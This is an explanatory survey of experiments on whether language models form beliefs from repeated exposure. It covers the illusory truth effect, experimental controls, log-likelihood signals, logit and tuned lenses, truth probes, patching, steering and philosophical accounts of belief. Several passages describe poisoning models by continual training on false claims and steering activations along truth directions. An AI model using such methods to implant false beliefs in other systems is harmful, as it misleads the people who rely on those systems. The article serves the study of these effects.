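# Do language models form beliefs from what they read? Experiments with repeated exposure and internal signals

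## The question, the basic experiment and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text. Researchers who study belief change in these models show a model the same claim many times, either in the text they ask it to continue or in the data they train it on. They then measure whether its answers, and the numbers it computes to produce them, move towards the claim. The work draws on an old finding in psychology that people tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen it before. It also matters in practice because developers keep training finished models on newly collected text, some of which is wrong.

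In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) asked a model for the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth, and it answered "puck". They then trained it further on short texts (encyclopedia entries, news items, social media captions, forum posts, academic prose) that call the object a ball, and saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints, during training. At the first checkpoint where the answer had changed, the model replied "ball" to the same question and added a chatty remark about being obsessed with that little rubber ball.

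Training may have changed only the model's wording, since some of the training texts were casual posts and the end of the answer resembles one. It may also have taught the model to associate one string of words about rubber and hockey more strongly with "ball" than with "puck", which might not affect its other answers. Or the model may now have something that works like a belief that hockey players use a ball, which should affect how it describes the game, reasons about equipment and responds to objections.

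The model's other answers at that checkpoint are mixed. When the researchers gave it a sentence to finish instead of a question, it described a puck without naming it, as a small, hard disc of vulcanized rubber that slides across the ice. Even before the extra training, the model answered "no" when asked whether the object was a puck. Some of the training texts are also about street hockey, where players do use a ball, so a model could learn from those texts without learning anything false.

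### Tokens, weights, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After "John took his hat and", the model gave "left" a probability of 31%, "went" 19% and "coat" 13%. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can always pick the most likely token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. If it always picks the most likely, the probability of an answer such as "puck" could fall from 90% to 55% and the user would still see the same answer. This is one reason to look at probabilities as well as answers.

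The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-3 has about 200 billion of them. Training runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed no matter how many prompts the model processes.

The model turns a prompt into probabilities by passing it through a stack of layers. The three-billion-weight model that Churina and colleagues examined has 36. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. A layer takes the token's activation from the layer below, adds information from earlier tokens (a step called attention), adds the result of a calculation on that token alone, and passes the sum to the next layer. The top layer's activation for the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.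 Unlike the weights, the activations change from prompt to prompt. With an open model, researchers can copy out the activations and check, for example, whether "puck" was still ahead of "ball" halfway up the stack when the model's final output was "ball".

A model's stated belief is its answer when someone asks whether a claim is true, or its rating of the claim. A belief signal is any measurement of output probabilities or activations that researchers offer as evidence of what the model takes to be true, and it can conflict with the stated belief.

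### Exposure in the prompt and exposure in training

In-context exposure means putting the text in the prompt, which changes the activations for that run but not the weights. Training exposure means training the model on the text, which changes the weights and so can affect the model's response to every later prompt. The hockey case is a kind of training exposure called continual pre-training, in which a finished model gets more next-token training on new text.

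Griffin and colleagues had to choose between the two routes when they adapted a human experiment for GPT-3. They couldn't present statements in one prompt and ask about them in a second, because GPT-3 carries nothing over between prompts. Training it on the statements would have changed its weights, but they thought this was closer to quizzing people on facts learnt at school than to a short laboratory session. They instead copied the earlier statements and ratings into the second prompt. This makes in-context exposure an odd model of memory, because the repeated text is still there, word for word, when the question arrives. The model can copy from it or use it as a hint about the answer someone wants.

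The route also affects what a model can do with the information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts both in the prompt and by fine-tuning (further training on a small data set). One test used fictional celebrities. For some, the name always came before the description, while for others the texts used both orders. The researchers then described a celebrity whose name had always come first and asked for the name. The model scored near the maximum with the texts in its prompt, but near zero after fine-tuning, because it was biased toward names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. Adding rephrasings, reversals and inferences to the training data closed the gap.

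In-context learning does not always outperform fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on artificial languages with formal grammars. Fine-tuning did better on new strings like those in training, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. Still, given the celebrity result, a model's failure to draw an obvious consequence from a trained claim does not prove that training left no trace, and findings about prompts may not hold for training.

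### The effect in people

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, trace the human finding to 1977, when Hasher and colleagues had college students rate 60 statements over three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements as more valid than those that appeared only once, whether or not the statements were true. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, people encounter statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later judge a mix of old and new ones. The effect is the difference between their ratings of the old and new statements.

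The illusory truth effect is not large. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. (The measure *g*, like *d*, is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.) An earlier meta-analysis, of studies up to 2006, found *d* = 0.53 for repeated statements compared with new ones, and people still think of the effect as about half a standard deviation. That is probably too high, since Ye and colleagues found signs that small studies with null results are missing from the literature, and corrected for it. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, retested people at intervals from no delay to a month and found an average rating of 4.52 for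 repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

The illusory truth effect grows with repetition, at least up to a point, though most studies show a statement three times or fewer. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the count.

The usual explanation is fluency, or ease of processing. People process a familiar statement faster and take that ease as a sign of truth, without noticing that it comes from repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that printing a statement in a more legible colour has a similar effect. According to the referential theory, a newer account that is compatible with the fluency explanation, repetition strengthens the links between concepts in memory, which makes the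 statement more coherent.

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the right answer, though it does little for wildly implausible statements. The task people do at first exposure matters more. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was *g* = 0.10 when participants judged truth at first exposure and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. With cues that a statement was false, the effect was slightly negative, at −0.18. Experiments on models involve the same choices, because a repeated text can come with a question about its truth, a notice that it is false, or neither.

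Another human effect, the mere exposure effect, is easy to confuse with this one. *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015) defines it as an improvement in attitude towards a neutral stimulus after repeated exposure. The stimulus need not be a claim; that study used smells. According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten presentations reliably produce the effect, and for some stimuli it reverses at thirty or more.

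In people, the effect of repetition seems specific to truth rather than part of a general liking for the familiar. Griffin and colleagues had 1,000 people rate statements for how true, interesting, important and cheerful they seemed. Prior exposure raised truth ratings by 0.26 on a six-point scale for a statement in the middle of the range, provided the first rating had been for something other than truth. The other three ratings did not reliably change.

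None of this shows that language models work the same way. Churina and colleagues use the analogy "purely as motivation, not equivalence", which seems right. The fluency account depends on a person feeling ease and mistaking its source. Next-token training doesn't require this. If "ball" keeps following a phrase about hockey, training raises the probability of "ball" there, even in a system that cannot judge truth. A model could therefore reproduce the human pattern for a different reason.

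### The experiment, step by step

Before any exposure, the researchers record the model's baseline answers to a set of questions, preferably in several wordings, along with the probabilities of the true answer and a false rival. They can use well-known facts, such as the one about the puck, to test whether exposure can overturn something the model already has, and invented claims to test whether it can add something new. Lampinen and colleagues used sentences like "femp are more dangerous than glon" for the second purpose.

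The researchers then expose the model to the material by putting a set number of copies in the prompt or a set number of documents in the training data. Afterward, they repeat the baseline questions and measure any belief signals they have chosen. They test the model again after a delay. For training exposure, the delay can be more training on other material. For in-context exposure, it can only be intervening text in the same prompt, because a fresh prompt returns the model to its baseline.

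Bouleimen and colleagues ran a version of this with the model in the role of a social media user. The model read five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and fifteen others appeared once each. With all five feeds still in the prompt, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers did this for 100 statements with ten different sets of filler, and ran every version three times. A strength of this design is that the model rates old and new statements in the same context. But each rated statement had appeared either five times or never, so the results can't show whether five showings have a different effect from one. The model also gave its ratings immediately, and the researchers didn't re-test it later.

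### What to compare with what

A shift towards the claim has many possible causes, and a sound study needs a comparison for each.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| The same question with no exposure text | The model would have given that answer anyway |
| Unrelated text of equal length, or equal training on ordinary text | Long prompts, or further training of any kind, disturb the answers |
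| One showing against many | A single mention does all the work |
| Identical copies against varied documents | The model has picked up a form of words and not the claim, or variety matters and the count does not |
| True claims beside false ones | The model has become less accurate in general, or more inclined to agree |
| Ratings of interest or importance beside truth | Everything familiar gets a higher rating |

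The first comparison works best when made item by item. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cognitive biases in language models, runs every test item with and without the trigger and counts only the difference as bias.

The second is a control run, which is easy to leave out. When Churina and colleagues trained a model on the same schedule without the false claims, its score on a commonsense reasoning test still fell by 0.15 or slightly more, roughly as much as in models of that size trained on falsehoods. Without this control, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the misinformation.

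*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses about the cleanest design available in a prompt: a fixed question, then one assertion repeated word for word *N* times, then a cue to answer. The experiment varies only *N*, and the extra copies add no evidence. But each copy also lengthens the prompt, so any filler condition has to grow with it to separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

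In training data, the count can mislead in another way. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, plots belief measures against the estimated number of times a model saw a relevant document in training. It cautions that this figure includes repeats, not only distinct documents. This matters because varied documents can look like independent sources. Ten copies of one sentence give a careful reader no more reason to accept it than one copy does, whereas ten separate reports might. Apparent agreement between sources could therefore explain why a model shifts after varied documents, but not why it shifts after verbatim copies.

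True claims are the control that studies of misinformation most often have reason to add. Repeated exposure might simply damage a model, so that it gets more questions of every kind wrong. If the experiment includes only false claims, the lost correct answers could be mistaken for persuasion. Repeating true claims as well, including some the model got wrong at baseline, helps distinguish the two explanations. A damaged model should do worse on the true claims too, while a model that takes up what it reads should improve on them. If truth ratings rise equally for true and false claims, the model may be absorbing content or may just favour whatever it has seen before, and the ratings alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

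## The internal signals and how each is computed

### The log-likelihood difference

The simplest belief signal comes from a model's output probabilities. Researchers ask a question, look up the probability the model gives to the true answer and to one false rival, and subtract the logarithms:

log *p*(true answer | question) − log *p*(false answer | question)

A positive value means the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the rival. Churina and colleagues define a model's belief as this preference and count an item as poisoned when the value is below zero.

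In an invented example, a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.60 and "ball" 0.03 before exposure. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about +3.0. After exposure, "puck" has 0.05 and "ball" 0.45, so the ratio is 1 to 9 and the logarithm is about −2.2. The signal has fallen by 5.2, so the odds of "puck" against "ball" have fallen by a factor of 180.

But probabilities of 0.0020 and 0.0001 also give +3.0, even though nearly all the probability lies on other continuations and the model will probably say something else. The difference doesn't show whether either answer is likely or which answer's probability changed. If "ball" rises from 0.03 to 0.30 and "puck" stays at 0.60, the difference falls to +0.7. The same happens if "puck" drops to 0.06 and "ball" stays at 0.03. Only the first case looks like the model moving toward the false claim, so a study should report both probabilities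 along with the difference.

Another problem is that longer answers start at a disadvantage. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and each extra token can only lower it. Churina and colleagues use the plain sum and write, incorrectly, that this makes answers of different lengths comparable. The error probably matters little in their study, since few answers had more than one token and the first token alone gave consistent results for those.

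Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, instead averaged the log-probability over an answer's tokens to score model outputs. Averaging can overcorrect for length. A rare three-token name whose first token has probability 0.01 and whose other two are then certain gets the same score as a one-token answer with probability 0.22. Neither method is neutral, but the length penalty mostly cancels when researchers score the same two answers before and after exposure. I would therefore put more weight on changes in the signal than on its sign.

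Probable wording can also be false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, the words "The city of Paris is not in", and the most probable country to follow was France, which makes the sentence false. The probability of a text correlated with its truth at 0.85 for plain statements about cities, but at −0.63 for negated ones. A log-likelihood difference from a single phrasing may therefore measure association between words more than truth.

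### The logit lens and its successors

The log-likelihood difference describes only the output of the final layer, while the logit lens shows which answer leads at earlier layers. The 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

After GPT-2's last layer, a fixed matrix of weights (the unembedding matrix) turns the final activation, a list of 1,600 numbers, into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies this same calculation to the activation of a middle layer. Since each layer adds something to the activation it receives, this amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing.

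Researchers study belief by subtracting the logit of the false answer's first token from the logit of the true answer's first token at each layer. The softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same total, so the difference in logits equals the difference in log-probabilities. For one-token answers, the top-layer value is therefore the difference in log-likelihood between the two answers, and the values at lower layers show how that difference develops.

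In GPT-2 the curve often makes sense. After "GPT-3, an", the middle layers favoured words like "enormous" and "massive", which were wrong but fitted the sentence. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, which is more relevant to studies of repetition, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it without its last word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the last few layers. A change confined to late layers can therefore come from copying earlier text.

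The lens works less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often just the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo, the lens was biased towards some tokens whatever the text, by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Belrose and colleagues warn against treating the curve as a belief that updates on evidence, since a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't drift in a direction that an observer can predict. Comparing the same layer before and after exposure is safer than comparing two layers, such as 10 and 20, in one run, because much of that layer's bias should cancel.

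The lowest layers are especially easy to misread. Churina and colleagues asked for the fastest animal and found a difference of about +18 for "cheetah" over "tiger" at layer 0, both early and late in the false training. They took this as a sign that the question's words still activated the correct knowledge. But they read the activation at the last token of the prompt, and at layer 0 no attention step has brought in information from earlier tokens, so the activation depends only on that last token, which might be a question mark. A question about the slowest animal would give the same +18 if it ended with the same token.

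Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens learns a matrix *A* and an offset *b* for each layer, which convert the activation *h* into *Ah* + *b* before the logit lens decodes it. Training adjusts *A* and *b* so that the decoded result matches the model's final output as closely as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. This removed most of the bias. A tuned lens trained for LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. That gives some support for using the same lens before and after training exposure, though fine-tuning on chat differs from training on false claims.

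The drawback is that the tuned lens learns to predict the final answer. If something in layer 12 makes "ball" a likely final answer, the lens can show "ball" before the model has computed it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the objection that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step.

The newer Jacobian lens is not trained on the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) measured how a small change in one layer's activation *h* alters the top layer's activation, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over a thousand prompts gave one matrix *J* per layer. The lens decodes *Jh* instead of *h*, which shows the words that an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts. If *J* leaves *h* unchanged, the result is the ordinary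 logit lens. The Jacobian lens covers only single-token words, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study of the method, also treats it as an approximation, because the effect of a change in a real model is not perfectly linear.

The plain logit lens remains in use because it takes little compute and needs no fitting. Churina and colleagues used it in 2026, as did *PatchLens* (2026), which presents such methods to non-experts. *PatchLens* cautions that a token ranked first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. All three lenses score words, which limits what they can show about belief. "Ball" may score highly because the model takes the claim to be true, or because the word has just appeared in the prompt.

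### Truth probes

A truth probe uses a model's activations to classify whole statements as true or false. To build one, researchers run statements known to be true or false through the model and save each statement's activation at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a simple classifier to separate the true statements from the false ones and test it on new statements. Most of the methods date from 2022 to 2024.

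Marks and Tegmark used statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". For LLaMA-2-13B, they saved the layer 15 activation at the full stop, because earlier tests suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. Their preferred probe uses the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones as the truth direction. To score a new statement, it multiplies the statement's activation by this direction, number by number, and adds up the products. A logistic function then converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1.

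Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the method works the same way with two. Suppose two true statements have the invented activations (4, 2) and (2, 4), and two false ones have (2, 1) and (0, 3). The true average is (3, 3) and the false average is (1, 2), so the truth direction is the difference between them, (2, 1). The midpoint between the averages, (2, 2.5), gets a score of zero. The score of (4, 2) is 2 × (4 − 2) + 1 × (2 − 2.5) = +3.5, which the logistic function turns into 0.97.

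Suppose that something, perhaps a longer prompt, a change of style, or a round of training on unrelated text, moves every activation halfway along the truth direction, by (1, 0.5). Every score then rises by 2.5.

| Statement | Activation | Score | Probability "true" | Score after the shift | Probability after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo is in Japan | (4, 2) | +3.5 | 0.97 | +6.0 | above 0.99 |
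| Toronto is in Canada | (2, 4) | +1.5 | 0.82 | +4.0 | 0.98 |
| Chicago is in Canada | (2, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | (0, 3) | −3.5 | 0.03 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The probe now classifies "Chicago is in Canada" as true, although nothing specific to Chicago has changed. The average true statement still scores 5 points above the average false one. A researcher who had shown the model the Chicago claim many times, and tested only that claim, would wrongly conclude that repetition had created a belief. To catch this mistake, the researcher would need to measure unrelated true and false statements in the same condition. Only a larger rise in the Chicago claim's score than in theirs would count as evidence of belief.

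Another remedy is to recompute the midpoint from statements measured after exposure. Marks and Tegmark always centre their data in a similar way. The new midpoint has to come from a balanced set of control statements, because if it came only from the repeated claims, the correction would also erase a real effect.

Churina and colleagues also use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar a layer's activations are in the clean and the poisoned model. CKA does not use a truth direction, so a low score means only that training has changed the layer, and the change could be in style as easily as in belief.

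### Logistic regression and the choice of direction

Many researchers fit the probe by logistic regression instead. The method adjusts the direction step by step until the probe gives high probabilities to the true statements and low ones to the false. If a straight line can separate the two sets and nothing stops the fitting early, the fitting settles on the line with the widest gap to the nearest points.

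In the example, logistic regression gives the direction (1, 1) instead of (2, 1). The two numbers add up to 6 for both true statements and to 3 for both false ones, so this direction separates them cleanly. Logistic regression finds it by ignoring whatever distinguishes Tokyo from Toronto, which might be the topic or the length of the name. The direction classifies well, but it no longer leads from false statements to true ones. Moving the average false statement along (1, 1) until its numbers add up to 6 puts it at (2.5, 3.5), while the average true statement is at (3, 3).

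Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of averages for this reason. When the test statements resemble the training statements, they multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix to adjust the classifier for variation unrelated to truth, but keep the original truth direction. On their larger models, the simple probe was about as accurate as the alternatives. Every type of probe they trained on the number comparisons also scored over 95% on Spanish-to-English translations, which suggests the direction is not tied to one topic.

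They also checked whether the probes had only learned to detect probable text. Probes trained on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings did well on some of the factual data sets, but worse than chance on others where true statements tend to be improbable. So the models' activations must contain something related to truth beyond plausibility. Because the statements were uncontroversial, the experiments can't show whether this is truth itself or something closely related, such as being commonly believed.

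### Finding a direction without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that did not depend on humans knowing the right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, they write one version ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and save the model's activations for each.

The two versions differ most obviously in the final word. To remove this difference, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. They then look for a direction that gives each pair two probabilities, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), with the smallest possible loss:

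loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and if it gives 0.9 to both versions, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs without using the correct answers.

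Swapping the first pair of probabilities, to 0.2 and 0.9, also gives a loss of 0.05. The method therefore finds an axis but not which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the labelling of the ends that gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which uses the correct answers and slightly favours their method. Averaged over five models and ten data sets, the method scored 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. So the activations hold much more usable information about the right answers than the unlabelled method recovers.

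In one test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The unlabelled probe's accuracy on that model did not fall, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after. This is a small result from one model, but it shows why researchers might want to examine activations, since text in the prompt can change a model's answers while a signal in its activations stays about the same.

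The loss does not specify truth, so any property that flips between the two versions of a question could satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference, and that the next most prominent may not be knowledge either. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variant that trains more stably but also relies on contrasts between paired statements. A later section covers tests of what such probes respond to.

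In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues studied why truth directions exist. They trained a one-layer model on invented data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then over a much longer period learned to separate true from false along a direction, which helped it predict later text. They found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models. On this account, a truth direction is useful because an error early in a document suggests more will follow. That makes it plausible that models use the direction, but it also suggests that the direction may partly track what kind of document the model is reading.

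### Activation patching

Lenses and probes can extract information from an activation, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and a classifier will use any pattern that correlates with its labels, even if no later layer responds to that pattern. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still stress that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network. To find out whether a signal matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

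In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples, then "The city of Toronto is in Canada", asked whether the statement was true or false, and saved all the activations. They then ran the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the one saved from the Toronto run. The later layers then ran on the replaced activation, and they recorded how far the output moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token.

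Three groups of activations mattered. Those over the city's name probably identify the city. Those over the end of the statement seem to encode a judgement of the whole statement, and the researchers built their probes on these. The third group already encoded the model's output, since decoding it directly gave words like "true" and "TRUE".

Churina and colleagues take an activation from a clean checkpoint of a model and patch it into the poisoned version at the last token of the prompt. They count an item as rescued if the log-likelihood difference goes from negative to zero or above. In the last few layers, the activation at that token already contains the clean model's answer, or something very close to it, so copying it across should restore the right answer wherever the false claim is stored. A rescue in those layers is therefore weaker evidence of where the belief is stored than a rescue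 from an early layer would be.

### Steering and the removal of heads

Steering shifts a model's activations along one chosen direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would give it the same probe score as the average true statement. They added it to the activations of false translations, such as a Spanish word with the wrong English meaning, and recorded how the model's balance between "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed. A result of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones.

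For LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that logistic regression found in the city statements scored 0.13, while the difference of averages from the same statements scored 0.77. The two probes were about equally accurate at classifying the translations, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed that one direction had nearly six times the effect of the other. In the 70-billion-weight model, the scores were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

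The difference-of-averages probe trained on likely and unlikely text was poor overall at telling true statements from false ones, but steering along its direction had a large effect, scoring 0.70 in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations also tend to be probable text. A probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much its direction affects the model's output.

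Steering results can be ambiguous. If an experiment measures only the balance between "TRUE" and "FALSE", steering might make the model favour the word "TRUE" without changing how it treats the claim. Good checks would include steering by the same amount in random directions, and asking questions whose answers follow from the claim but are neither "true" nor "false".

Schouten and colleagues came closer to the second of these. They gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in some water, followed by a conclusion, such as that the children are wet. They moved the premise's activation along the truth direction and checked whether the conclusion's activation moved along it too. It did to some extent, and they conclude that these directions are one cause of how a model uses earlier text. This is better evidence than a change in one output word, but they measured the outcome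 with the same kind of probe, so it doesn't show that the model would act differently.

Researchers can also remove parts of the model. Each attention step has several heads that run in parallel and bring in different information from earlier tokens. Churina and colleagues set the output of one head to zero at the last token of the prompt and measured the log-likelihood difference again. If the difference falls, the head was pushing the model toward the true answer, and if it rises, the head was pushing the model away from it.

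A large change shows that the head contributes to the answer under those conditions, but not that it stores the fact, since it may only carry information that other parts of the model supply. A small change is also hard to interpret, because another head may bring in the same information. Zero is not always a neutral value either. In their criticism of the logit lens, Belrose and colleagues point out that the contributions of layers can be far from zero on average and that the rest of the model may come to rely on this. Deleting a head could then disturb the answer for reasons unrelated to the information it carries. Replacing its output with its average over many prompts would be a gentler test. Churina and colleagues interpret their patching and head-removal results as evidence about where a model expresses a belief, and do not claim that those parts are necessary for it.

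## What a signal must do to count as belief

Patching and steering can show that a signal affects a model's answers. Whether the signal is a belief also depends on what "belief" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

### Three meanings of "belief"

Churina and colleagues use it for a preference between rival facts, such as "puck" over "ball".

Other researchers use "belief state" for a running estimate of something hidden behind the text. Suppose a string of heads and tails comes from one of two weighted coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Someone who starts out considering both coins equally likely should give the first coin a probability of 67% after one head and 80% after two. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for such estimates in off-the-shelf language models. The models read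 long sequences from a hidden Markov model, which is like the coins except that the hidden source can change at each step. Linear probes could decode the estimate from the models' activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) applies the term to the answer a model is heading towards while it reasons in writing. Probes that pooled activations from many tokens could predict the final answer to exam questions, while probes on single tokens performed near chance.

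A model may also represent what someone else believes. In a typical test story, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the model has to say where the absent character will look for it. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that some attention heads mainly encode the view of an all-knowing observer, while others encode the character's view as well. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes in prompt wording easily disrupt these representations, but that editing the activations could correct a model's wrong inferences about what people think.

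Exposure experiments concern whether a model's preference between rival claims amounts to taking one of them as true. The other two meanings suggest other explanations for that preference. After reading twenty times that hockey players hit a ball, a model may have revised its estimate of what kind of document it is reading, or it may represent the writer as someone who believes this. Either could raise the probability of "ball" in that prompt without changing what the model takes to be true about hockey.

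### What each philosophical account would accept

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief, in everyday use, as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Philosophers disagree about what regarding something as true consists of, and their answers call for different experiments.

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. Someone who believes that hockey players use a puck will buy one for a game, infer that it slides better than it rolls, and feel surprised when a ball appears on the ice. For a language model, the evidence would be a wide range of answers and decisions in which the claim makes a difference. The AI company Anthropic applies a similar test to facts implanted by training, and expects a model that believes one to apply it in relevant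 contexts as well as repeat it. A direct question tests only one of these dispositions. The hockey model that answered "ball" but went on describing a flat rubber disc would be a mixed case, which the account allows. It is less clear how to treat feelings, because nobody knows whether a model has any, and someone who requires them for belief can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model believes something.

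Representationalists look for belief in a system's internal states. Schwitzgebel, quoted in Downes (2025), summarises their view as requiring the right kind of content to play the right causal role in a person's cognition. He rejects this view because he thinks it assumes too much about how minds are built. A representationalist would accept a probe result as a start, but would then want an intervention to show that the model relies on what the probe found. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet the main conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have stable dispositions to act.

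The two accounts can disagree about the same model. If a model gave consistent advice about pucks in every setting but no probe could find a truth direction in it, a dispositionalist could still say the model held the belief, while a representationalist would say that nobody had yet shown that it did.

### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that having beliefs means behaving in ways that others can predict by assuming beliefs, desires and reasonable rationality. This view, called interpretationism, requires the predictions to succeed but doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives a way to check whether the predictions succeed.

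They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case the researchers put 16 separate prompts to the model. Three asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to test the patient. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number per case, *z*, standing for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision the formula was:

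logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*)

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the researchers estimate α and β for each prompt. With invented values of α = 2.77 and β = 2, a model would answer "yes" 50% of the time when *z* is 0.20, 88% when it is 0.40 and 16% when it is 0.10. The researchers require β to be positive so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some limit like this, the test would be meaningless, because a flexible enough formula can produce any set of answers from a single number.

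To test the idea, they inferred *z* from a model's probability judgments and used it to predict the model's decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions to predict the judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

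Some of the prompts posed the same decision in different words. A model should make the same choice whether it is told to act above a probability of 20%, offered a bet that wins four points or loses one, or told that missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. Smolin and Wilder still think these models can have degrees of belief, because their answers vary systematically with *z*, though not on the scale given in the prompt.

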